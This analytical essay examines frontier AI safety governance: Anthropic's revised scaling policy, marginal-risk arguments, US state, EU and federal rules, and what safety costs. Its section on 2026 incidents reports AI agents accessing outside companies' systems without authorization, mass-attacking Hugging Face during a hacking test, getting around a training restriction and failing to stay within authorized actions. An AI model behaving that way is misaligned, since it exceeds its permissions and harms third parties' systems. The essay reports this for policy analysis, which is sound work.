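- If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

The appendix does not require Anthropic to delay when a close competitor has weak safeguards, which is the case that worries the critics most, or when Anthropic can't tell how careful its competitors are. The company concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. Both duties to delay require good evidence about rivals, so secrecy in the industry leaves Anthropic free to proceed.

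Anthropic has amended the policy several times since. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that the threshold for AI research means a doubling in the rate of AI progress, not merely in researchers' productivity. It also stated that Anthropic "remain[s] free" to pause whenever it sees fit. Later that month, version 3.2 let the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that chooses some of its directors, request external reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for new weapons. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, kept the appendix on competitors.

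### Was Anthropic right to drop the promise?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defends it on broader grounds than the collective action problem. He thinks a safety policy should reduce risk as much as possible relative to the commercial burden it imposes, because rules that burden a company heavily and achieve little tend to provoke a backlash. He thinks the old policy worked well when it set a demanding but achievable goal. It got many teams at Anthropic to cooperate on making the models hard to trick into helping with weapons, which he doubts would have happened otherwise.

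To meet the next set of goals, Anthropic would have needed to protect its weights against the most capable governments, and Karnofsky saw no way to do that in the time available without stopping development, perhaps for years. The policy also gave the company an incentive to find that a model hadn't crossed a threshold, because announcing that it had would mean adopting very burdensome safeguards or pausing. Karnofsky wanted the people assessing the risk to be able to report it honestly.

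He doesn't rule out a unilateral pause in all circumstances. But he thinks that in the political climate of early 2026 it would have made Anthropic look deluded and helped its rivals raise money and recruit staff. He believes that some of those rivals would have treated a pause as an opportunity, and that the company in the lead is in a better position to propose that everyone slow down. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, likewise said that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

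Williams and Freund disliked the change at first. They worried that without the promise Anthropic was more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, since breaking the promise would have brought scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. They thought an actual pause would also have shown the world that the danger was serious, which a Risk Report can't do. They worried too that other companies might copy the weaker promises without the new reporting. And they argued that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should have been campaigning harder for regulation.

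They came to a more favourable view after comparing Anthropic's alternatives. It could have kept its promise and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise formally but used the exception, and then it would have been tempted to argue that its models added little danger even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise openly and report on the risks, which they thought the best of the three. They noted that Anthropic hadn't removed any existing safeguard, and they hadn't expected it to pause anyway. They still thought it could have made more promises that didn't depend on rivals, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals, and pointed out that it would largely be assessing its own work.

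The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is more critical of the company. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he credits it with admitting the change before it had to, but says it broke a promise that people had relied on. Some had decided whether to work for Anthropic or support it partly because of that promise. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them "to a mast". One employee had rebuked a critic for doubting that the conditions for a pause were clear. Habryka says Karnofsky had always been more cautious about what the policy promised.

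Mowshowitz objects that a company which has dropped one set of commitments can't expect people to rely on the next, though he doesn't argue that Anthropic should have paused merely because it had said it would. He is also unmoved by the pledge to match careful competitors, since "reality does not grade on a curve". He expects the company to use worse rivals as an excuse to go ahead almost regardless of risk, and he thinks this makes others less willing to make sacrifices for safety.

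The argument from honesty seems right that an openly conditional policy is better than a promise the company does not intend to keep. But it only compares two policies for a company that would continue in either case, and does not show whether continuing is safe enough. Anthropic's case for continuing also depends on its being more careful than whoever would replace it at the frontier. That may be true, but every developer can believe it about itself.

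Supporters and critics of version 3.0 mostly agree that Anthropic was unlikely to pause alone for as long as the old policy might have required. This is fairly strong evidence for the critics who blame competition. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI to build a more safety-minded company, and it still found that it couldn't promise to keep its own risks acceptable regardless of what rivals did. But this is not evidence that developers would resist a common rule. In the policy, Anthropic says the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all frontier developers and judge their safety arguments.

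### How every developer can add nothing while the danger grows

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy lets the company justify going ahead partly by marginal risk, the danger its models add to what rivals' models already cause. If it does so when the industry's total risk is high, it must publish what it knows about competitors, explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report. Otherwise the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy can approve it.

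These are real checks, but marginal risk can mislead even an honest company. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that three developers have each trained a model that would help a terrorist make a weapon. A terrorist needs only one such model, so the yearly chance of a catastrophe is zero if no developer releases its model and 5% if one or more do. Each developer expects the other two to release, calculates that its own release would add no risk, and goes ahead. The yearly chance of a catastrophe is now 5%, although the three marginal risks add up to zero.

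A year later each developer has a stronger model, and any one of these models would raise the chance to 8%. The developers make the same comparison and get the same answer. The chance has risen from zero to 8%, though no developer has found that its own model made things worse.

Each developer has calculated correctly, but it treats the other two releases as fixed when its rivals are making the same calculation about it. Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as taking account of the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". In the example, the three developers could avoid those risks by acting together, though none could do so alone.

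A defender of balancing can reply that a single developer must treat its rivals' decisions as given. If the other two will release their models regardless, the third loses revenue by holding back, and its customers lose a useful product, for no gain in safety. That is true in the example, but only because any one model creates the whole danger. If each model instead had an independent 5% chance of escaping human control, the third developer would raise the chance of at least one escape from about 9.8% to about 14.3%, which is hardly negligible. So marginal risk is a better excuse for releasing a model that criminals might misuse than for building one that its own developer might lose control of.

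If a company may not count models that its rivals haven't released yet, the first of the three developers has to accept responsibility for the whole 5%, and the chain never starts. OpenAI's framework comes closer to this rule than Anthropic's old exception from 2024, which applied even when a rival was only on track to pass a threshold. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer had built or released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI had to confirm this rigorously, judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer.

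OpenAI's conditions still give the least careful developer considerable influence. The requirement that OpenAI stay more protective than that developer becomes easier to meet as that developer becomes less careful. The condition on overall risk counts only the risk that one more developer adds, so a second or third developer in the example could meet it.

In the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind, Google's AI research company, presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It set no minimum comparable to OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards stronger than those of a less careful rival. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* takes a similar approach to Google DeepMind's, but includes much more reporting and a few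 promises that hold regardless of what rivals do.

These clauses may change. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules after one of that summer's incidents.

### When the precautions failed

In 2026 several AI systems reached computers outside the companies testing them. Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude* recounts that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had accessed real companies' systems without authorization in three incidents. The news agency Anadolu reported that these happened during misconfigured tests going back to April. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

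OpenAI had a larger incident. Between 11 and 13 July, its AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. METR, which investigated, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and coverage in Fortune, OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. That was a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face had made it public.

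Both companies then stopped some of their work. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused the riskier kinds of training for several weeks. For two weeks in August, OpenAI paused the training that prepares its latest models for release. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026).

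After another incident on 20 September, in which an agent got around a restriction during training, OpenAI paused much more of its work. According to the Press Trust of India, it stopped all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved giving them tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier cases in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. By the end of the month the company had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorized to do.

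The order of events supports the critics. The companies weighed the risks of these tests beforehand and judged them acceptable, and in several cases that mistake harmed outsiders' computers. OpenAI wasn't the first to discover the largest failure. The broadest restrictions came after the incidents, when the companies had new evidence and had been publicly embarrassed. Learning from mistakes may be adequate for a break-in at another company, but not for an irreversible catastrophe.

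OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is a partial exception, because the company acted on what the model might be able to do. Reuters reported that on 7 August OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the highest danger level for hacking in its framework, and paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had reached that level, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected organisations, with its strongest hacking abilities restricted. A critic might see two days as very short, though OpenAI had spent some weeks on the safeguards by then.

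Defenders can point out that the companies did stop. In the simplest race model, a developer gains nothing by slowing down alone, yet OpenAI kept its new flagship model, GPT-6.1 Astra, off the market when no law required it to, while Anthropic and Google went on announcing theirs. If the gaps between companies are as small as Amodei says, a pause of several weeks uses up a noticeable part of any lead.

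It is harder to tell why OpenAI shelved the release. A model that ignores its instructions is a bad product, and a company whose agents break into other firms can expect lawsuits, lost customers and attention from Congress. So the decision doesn't show that OpenAI would give up revenue to prevent a danger that customers can't see. But a frontier developer halted a release late in the process and survived, which makes it harder to claim that competition rules out any pause.

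### Anthropic crosses its own threshold

In November 2026 Anthropic reached the point that older versions of its policy were written to prepare for. METR had spent several months inside the company studying how much Anthropic's AI systems were speeding up its research. The main finding, reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), was that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives METR's range for this estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, and adds that METR thinks AI is probably responsible for most of the increase.

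METR also reviewed the August Risk Report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This is a better check than the self-grading that Williams and Freund feared, because an outside body saw private data and publicly disagreed with the company. But readers could verify only part of it. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had "redacted a lot" because the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster.

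Five days later Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. In the filing, which Zinner quotes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The day before the filing, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably hadn't met the threshold by itself. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

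Karnofsky had argued that Anthropic would assess its models more honestly if crossing a threshold didn't force it to pause, and this announcement fits his prediction. Nine months after dropping the promise, the company declared that it had crossed a very serious threshold, based on a forecast, when it could have waited for proof. But it was also about to sell shares and had legal reasons to be frank with investors. A critic could add that the declaration was easier to make because less depended on it. The older policy would have required much stronger security before Anthropic went on, while the new one requires it to carry out the work it planned and report on it, and to delay only if it is clearly ahead or all its rivals are demonstrably careful.

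Even so, by delaying for six weeks Anthropic voluntarily did roughly what the old policy might have required, though for much less time than Karnofsky thought full protection would take. If METR's central estimate is right, six weeks in late 2026 are worth about twelve weeks of progress at the previous year's pace, so the delay gives up more progress than its length suggests. Mowshowitz had promised in April to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused "for an extended period" and gave up something important by doing so. It is debatable whether six weeks is enough, but it is more than he expected.

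Anthropic now also has outside shareholders to satisfy. It began trading on 19 November and ended the day worth $1.75 trillion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must by law balance its shareholders' interests with the public good. Amodei said that day that it would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and would remain under human control. Taken literally, this condition makes no exception for competition from rivals and goes well beyond the company's written policy. Sharma (2026) wrote in Fortune's *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* that the filing shows who can pause a release, and urged investors to test whether that authority would hold if the company missed a revenue target.

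As of December 2026, Anthropic's delay has some weeks left to run, so outsiders cannot yet judge whether the company will keep to its condition. OpenAI attached a similar condition to its September pause, saying it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. Like Anthropic, it decides for itself when its condition is met.

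## What have laws written as compromises required?

In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that went some way towards letting someone other than the developer judge whether a model is safe enough, but the governor vetoed it. The American state laws that followed mostly require developers to describe their precautions, while letting them choose which to take.

### California's two bills

State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047, the bill that failed, and SB 53, which became law a year later. SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations and $100 million to train. It aimed to prevent "critical harms", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. SB 53 uses the same amount of computing to define a frontier model, but reserves its main duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.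 It deals with "catastrophic" risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in one incident.

| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed September 2024) | SB 53 (signed September 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards before release | Test whether the model could cause critical harm, take reasonable care to prevent it, and don't release the model if an unreasonable risk remains | Publish a framework explaining how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and follow it |
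| Liability | The attorney general could sue for damages as well as fines | No new duty of care; the attorney general can seek fines for breaking the disclosure rules or the company's own framework |
| Shutdown | Before training, be able to shut down every copy the developer controls | None |
| Audits | A yearly independent audit from 2026 | None, but the company must report how far it used outside evaluators |
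| Disclosure | Publish a safety protocol, with redactions, and report safety incidents within 72 hours | Publish the framework and a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for later violations, where there was harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation |

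Under SB 1047, the developer in the earlier example, whose model gives some unknown amount of help with a dangerous virus, would have had to judge whether releasing the model created an unreasonable risk. If the developer judged badly, the attorney general could have asked a court to stop the release. But the bill did not require any agency to approve models in advance, so the attorney general would have needed to learn of the danger in time.

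SB 53 contains no such ban, and it permits the release if the developer's own framework does. If the framework commits the developer to holding back a model like this one, the attorney general can seek a fine if the developer releases it anyway.

Making a company keep its published promises still has some value, because frontier safety frameworks were previously voluntary. However, SB 53 lets a company change its framework whenever it likes, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law took effect in January 2026. In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and nothing in the law prevented this. A law that enforces only the promises companies choose to make also gives them a reason to promise less.

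SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $100 million for a first violation involving a model that cost $1 billion in computing to train. Under SB 53 the maximum is $1 million, which is less than a millionth of Anthropic's market value after its first day of trading. A large developer would probably worry more about the publicity than the fine.

SB 1047 was itself a compromise. When courts decide whether somebody took reasonable care, they commonly compare the burden of a precaution with the likelihood and size of the harm it would have prevented. A developer could therefore have argued that a safeguard cost too much, but the bill would have moved the final judgement from the company to a court.

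The bill also limited the argument from marginal risk. In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (2025), the legal scholar Peter Salib recounts that critics found early drafts too vague about when a model had caused a disaster. The sponsors then excluded harm caused by information that people could easily find elsewhere, but they didn't count other models covered by the bill as places to find it, so three developers with equally dangerous models couldn't each have excused a release by pointing to the other two.

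### Why the governor vetoed one and signed the other

When he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom agreed that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public a "false sense of security" when smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous. He also thought it wrong to apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions even when no one was using it in a risky setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing, and worried about holding back useful innovation.

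After the veto, a group of experts Newsom had convened recommended a "trust but verify" approach, with more transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. SB 53, which he signed exactly a year after the veto, includes all three. Newsom said California had shown that it could protect its communities while its AI industry thrived, and that the new law "strikes that balance". In his signing message, he added that the state should align its rules with any federal standards that were at least as protective.

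SB 53 doesn't answer Newsom's main objection to the 2024 bill. It also singles out large models regardless of how people use them, and its revenue threshold exempts smaller companies from most of its duties. If size was the wrong test in 2024, it still was in 2025. Newsom could reply that a crude test matters less when the duties are light, since a company wrongly covered only has to publish some documents. That defence is reasonable, but it means that the weight of the duties mattered more to his decision than how the bill chose its targets.

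### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 in a form closer to SB 1047. By Salib's account, it applied to developers that spent at least $100 million on training and required them to publish a safety protocol and adopt "appropriate" safeguards against "unreasonable" risks of a disaster that would kill more than 100 people or do over $1 billion of damage. It also prohibited releasing any model that would create such a risk. The attorney general could have asked a court to enforce this and sought up to $10 million in penalties for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

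Salib, who is generally sceptical of AI regulation, defended the bill against people who shared his worries about catastrophe but kept opposing the laws meant to prevent it. They complained that its terms were vague, that the state lacked the resources to enforce it, that fines would hurt small companies more than large ones, and that there might be too few independent auditors. He replied that most of these complaints would apply to almost any law. The bill let developers choose their own safeguards, barred private lawsuits and capped penalties. He thought its opponents needed to describe a better law and give some reason to expect Congress to pass it, but had done neither.

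Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amend it, and they passed the amendments in March 2026. The final version drops the duty to adopt appropriate safeguards and the ban on releasing dangerous models. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The maximum penalty falls to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York is stricter than California in some respects, because it requires incident reports within 72 hours and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. But the office can't require developers to get its approval before releasing a model. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

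Salib predicted that states would be more likely to copy each other's safety laws than to write conflicting ones. New York did copy California, but it did so by weakening its own bill. His advice to accept the law on offer still makes sense for the final version, since some disclosure is better than none. But he had defended a bill with a duty to prevent disasters, and New York dropped that duty to make its rules much the same as California's.

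Unlike California and New York, Illinois requires annual audits by outsiders, under SB 315. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm briefing, groups these audits with the transparency plans and incident reports required by recent state laws. According to the same firm, California has also created a process for validating AI auditors, which might ease the shortage of auditors that opponents of the New York bill feared.

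An annual audit gives someone outside the company a chance to find out that its safeguards don't work. But it is a poor way to stop a particular release, because developers release models several times a year, and the public could be using a dangerous model for months before an auditor looked at it. Even an auditor who found the problem earlier could only report it, not block the release.

### What the European Union can enforce

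The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts stronger duties on developers. Its rules for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" apply by default to any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. A developer must:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and mitigate the risks it could pose across the EU
- report serious incidents without undue delay
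- protect the model and the computers that run it against theft and intrusion.

The second duty is the important one, since a developer that merely describes a serious risk hasn't mitigated it.

These duties began in August 2025, although developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The European Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million.

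If its evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also require the developer to restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. No American state law discussed here gives a regulator comparable authority.

Even so, a developer doesn't need the Commission's permission to release a model. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the computing threshold or learning that it will, so officials may well hear about a model before the public does. They would still have to gather evidence and act quickly to prevent a release, and the Commission is more likely to intervene after a model is on the market.

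A code of practice explains how developers can comply with the AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, and to send the Commission a report on the model by the time they release it. Each company applies this safety condition to itself, but a regulator can examine its reasoning and disagree. Chatham House calls the code "highly contested" and points out that it isn't binding, which leaves it vulnerable to geopolitical pressure. However, a company that refuses to sign the code must still obey the Act.

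Chatham House's doubts about capacity are harder to dismiss. It puts funding for implementing and enforcing the whole AI Act at just €1 billion, and finds that regulators in general lack the computing power and technical staff to evaluate frontier models independently and depend heavily on what developers tell them. It also reports that France and Germany, citing competitiveness, successfully pressed for weaker rules on these models before the act passed. So the EU's duties are also a compromise, though it left the power to intervene in place.

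In 2026 the EU postponed a different part of the act. An amending law known as the digital omnibus entered into force on 27 July, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It delayed the duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan, from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, to August 2028. These duties depend on how an AI system is used, whereas the duties on frontier models apply whatever the use. The omnibus is good evidence that the EU is willing to relax AI rules, but it did not change the August 2026 start of enforcement against frontier developers.

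### Approval in June, self-policing in September

The US government has come closer to controlling releases than any state has, without a law on AI safety. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that created a framework for vetting the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Participation was supposed to be voluntary. But that same month the government stopped one developer's models and chose another's customers, according to O'Brien's Associated Press report, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

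Days after unveiling two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic took them offline to comply with a directive that blocked foreign nationals from using them. The government worried that hackers could use such models against critical computer networks. Two weeks later, it let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 again to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. At the administration's request, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers the administration had approved. OpenAI complied but said such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default".

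So the government can stop a frontier model, and two leading developers obeyed at once. This weakens the claim that nobody could make them wait. But the government improvised its June action in response to one danger, and officials could reverse it as easily as they had imposed it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had finalised its voluntary testing framework in August without publishing it. Outsiders therefore can't tell what the tests involve, what result would count as too dangerous, or what would happen to a developer that released a model anyway. Without a standing rule, this kind of approval depends on the views of whoever is in office.

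The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed with Trump on 29 September, relies on the companies instead. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI in general. The one-page document commits each company to four layers of control:

- Internal controls that monitor models during training and use, especially for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and that keep them from hacking into systems
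- An internal team to check that the controls work and fix any problems
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the controls
- A committee of independent board members to oversee the other three.

Each company chooses its own auditor. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the signatories did not agree on a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, though they promised to meet regularly to set standards. The law also limits what the companies can settle among themselves. Crowell & Moring warns that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and mentions that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to pace AI development.

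Trump called the accord "morally binding" and, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing". The signatories accepted that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law as the technology evolves, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). For now, a company that ignored the accord would break no law, and one that followed every step could still release a model its auditor had criticised.

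### What the Super Intelligence Force has asked for

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. At its launch, it was given no role in enforcing the accord (El Cronista, *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*). When it met on 15 October, the Force adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for working out how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, but discussed no new laws or rules (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

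It did tell developers it would not tolerate late notification of incidents or inadequate efforts to correct them. Its first case concerned Anthropic, whose AI agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website during tests between May and August. Clayton said officials told the company immediately to help those affected, patch its systems and make sure it didn't happen again. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026), he said that a developer is responsible if its product hacks a website, and cited the visa case as a reason to consider compulsory incident reports. He also wanted to keep the government informed without "holding people back from making these developments". The duties he had in mind therefore concerned what developers report and repair more than when they may proceed.

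On 3 December the administration and the signatories set dates for parts of the accord. According to a White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By the same day they are to announce a process for internal controls, including ones to stop models from getting into computer systems unexpectedly. They committed to having minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then.

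These dates make the accord easier to check than it was in September. Anyone will be able to ask in January whether Meta, for instance, has hired its auditor. But the companies can meet every deadline by appointing people, writing standards and holding meetings, and none of the deadlines requires a particular model to be safe. As of early December, the first deadline is several weeks away.

Londono, of the free-market Cato Institute, considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but thinks it leaves questions open. Nat Purser, whose research institute wants mandatory audits for every frontier developer, said in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) that oversight gets harder as models grow more powerful. That is a reason to want checks that improve as fast as the models do. Hiring an auditor is a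 start, but an auditor whom the company selects and may ignore has limited influence when the company is in a hurry.

### Disclosure and what it has led to

Critics see these compromises as replacing prevention with disclosure, and they are right about the California and New York bills. Both legislatures had passed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of disaster, and both final laws left it out. But neither ban had ever been in force. As Salib pointed out in 2025, no state then had a law aimed at catastrophic AI risk, so even a modest disclosure law added something. The criticism fits the EU less well, because the Commission can now order changes to a model or have it withdrawn.

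SB 53 is also rather weak as a disclosure law. It treats loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside tests designed to provoke this, and only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and it is debatable whether the attack met either definition. SB 1047's definition was broader, and included a model acting on its own in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

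Stricter reporting rules might not have revealed the attack sooner, because OpenAI was slow to notice its agents' part in it. A broader duty to report might have revealed Anthropic's three break-ins earlier, if the company knew about them before it disclosed them.

Defenders of these laws say lawmakers should start with transparency because it produces the evidence and expertise needed to write good rules. The record so far only partly supports this. Most of the important evidence about frontier developers in 2026 came from sources other than these laws. Hugging Face detected the attack on its own systems, and METR learned how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating because Anthropic gave it access. The defenders have a better case on expertise, since New York is setting up a specialised office, California is preparing to validate auditors, and the Commission can conduct its own evaluations.

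They are also right that duties have grown, and anyone who predicted in 2025 that laws would never require more than disclosure was too pessimistic. Illinois brought back the yearly audits that disappeared with SB 1047, and New York set a shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents. In Washington, Clayton is considering mandatory reports, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a bill in Congress that would add audits for AI systems that help build their successors.

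But the new American duties have mostly added ways to find out about danger, and none has restored the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. SB 53, for example, requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. If a summary described a model that the company might not be able to control, the office would know about the danger before the public did, but SB 53 would give it no power to stop the company from using or releasing the model.

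## How much competitiveness do safety rules cost?

The American laws that passed mainly require frontier developers to publish documents and report incidents, which costs them very little. Other precautions, such as holding a finished model back for months or protecting its weights from a foreign government, could cost a great deal. People who say safety costs little tend to be thinking of tests and documents, while those who say it would make the United States lose the race with China tend to be thinking of delays.

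### What tests and paperwork cost

Claudia Wilson, an analyst at the Center for AI Policy, made an early estimate in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety* (2024). She put the price of a good set of pre-release tests at about $235,000, which was 0.12% of the estimated $191 million cost of training Google's Gemini model and 0.3% of the $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. She concluded that there was "no tradeoff" between AI safety and American primacy, but the price of tests is weak support for such a broad conclusion.

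The blogger Scott Alexander gave a more generous estimate of the cost of safety rules in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, written before 2026. He started from two nonprofits that test frontier models, METR and Apollo Research, whose budgets he estimated at $5 million and $15 million a year. He raised the figure to $25 million for a large company, which would pay higher salaries. That is a thousandth of the $25 billion he took as the minimum cost of training a model such as GPT-6. People at frontier developers told him that most of the burden would come from complexity, staffing and delay, and suggested 1% instead. He guessed that campaigners' next requests, for outside audits and for chips that report their location, might add another 1%.

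Wilson and Alexander agree on testing's share of training costs but not on its price. His tests cost about a hundred times as much as hers, and the shares match only because he assumed that training would cost over a hundred times as much too. At his price, testing would have added 13% to the cost of Gemini. Testing therefore stays cheap relative to training only if training budgets grow about as fast as the cost of the tests. Good tests are also getting harder to write. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, warns that models are improving faster than the evaluations meant to measure them, and METR's study of Anthropic's research took several months.

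Official estimates help less, because they cover other companies or other costs. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US*, from the free-market American Enterprise Institute (AEI), examines California's privacy rules for ordinary businesses. The state estimated that a business's first year of risk assessments would take 120 hours. AEI distrusted such figures and asked chatbots to play compliance officers, and two of them projected 400 to 580 hours. The version of the analysis on LessWrong gives an official first-year cost of $21,874 to $32,810 per business for the rules on automated decisions.

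A chatbot's guess is poor evidence, but even if the official figure is too low by a factor of five, the upper end would be about $164,000, which would hurt a small firm but make no difference to a company that trains frontier models. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 lists "unknown but potentially significant" costs to the state, such as the cost of enforcing the whistleblower protections. Those costs would fall on taxpayers, so they wouldn't affect a developer's position against its rivals.

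Alexander thinks people who fear safety rules often have in mind a different type of law, such as Colorado's AI Act of 2024. It requires schools, hospitals and other institutions that use AI to make decisions to assess those decisions for discrimination every year. This burdens thousands of users, many of them small, and some may give up on AI. Rules about catastrophic risk mostly apply to a few very large developers. Alexander expects China to compete hardest in putting AI to use, in factories and drones for example, so a law that discourages ordinary users might help China more than one that makes OpenAI run more tests.

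### Money and months

Alexander's figures can show how much of the American lead a given expense would use up. He estimates that the United States has ten times as much computing power as China, and that this is worth a lead of one to two years. If a rule adds a fraction c to the cost of training, the same budget buys 1/(1 + c) as much computing. The time lost is then

T × log₁₀(1 + c),

where T is the one to two years that a tenfold advantage is worth. The table applies this formula to his estimates, and to his calculation of what would happen if the United States sold China its advanced chips.

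| Change | American advantage in computing | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, safety policies and reports (1% of training cost) | 10 times to 9.9 times | 2 to 3 days |
| The same with audits and chip tracking (2%) | 10 times to 9.8 times | 3 to 6 days |
| Rules that double the cost of training | 10 times to 5 times | 4 to 7 months |
| Sales of advanced chips to China | 10 times to about 2 times | 8 to 17 months |

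Alexander acknowledged that if his estimate were ten times too low and there were ten such rules, they would double the cost and could decide a close race. But nothing under discussion when he wrote would have added nearly that much. He also thought it strange that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules said they wanted to beat China but supported selling it chips.

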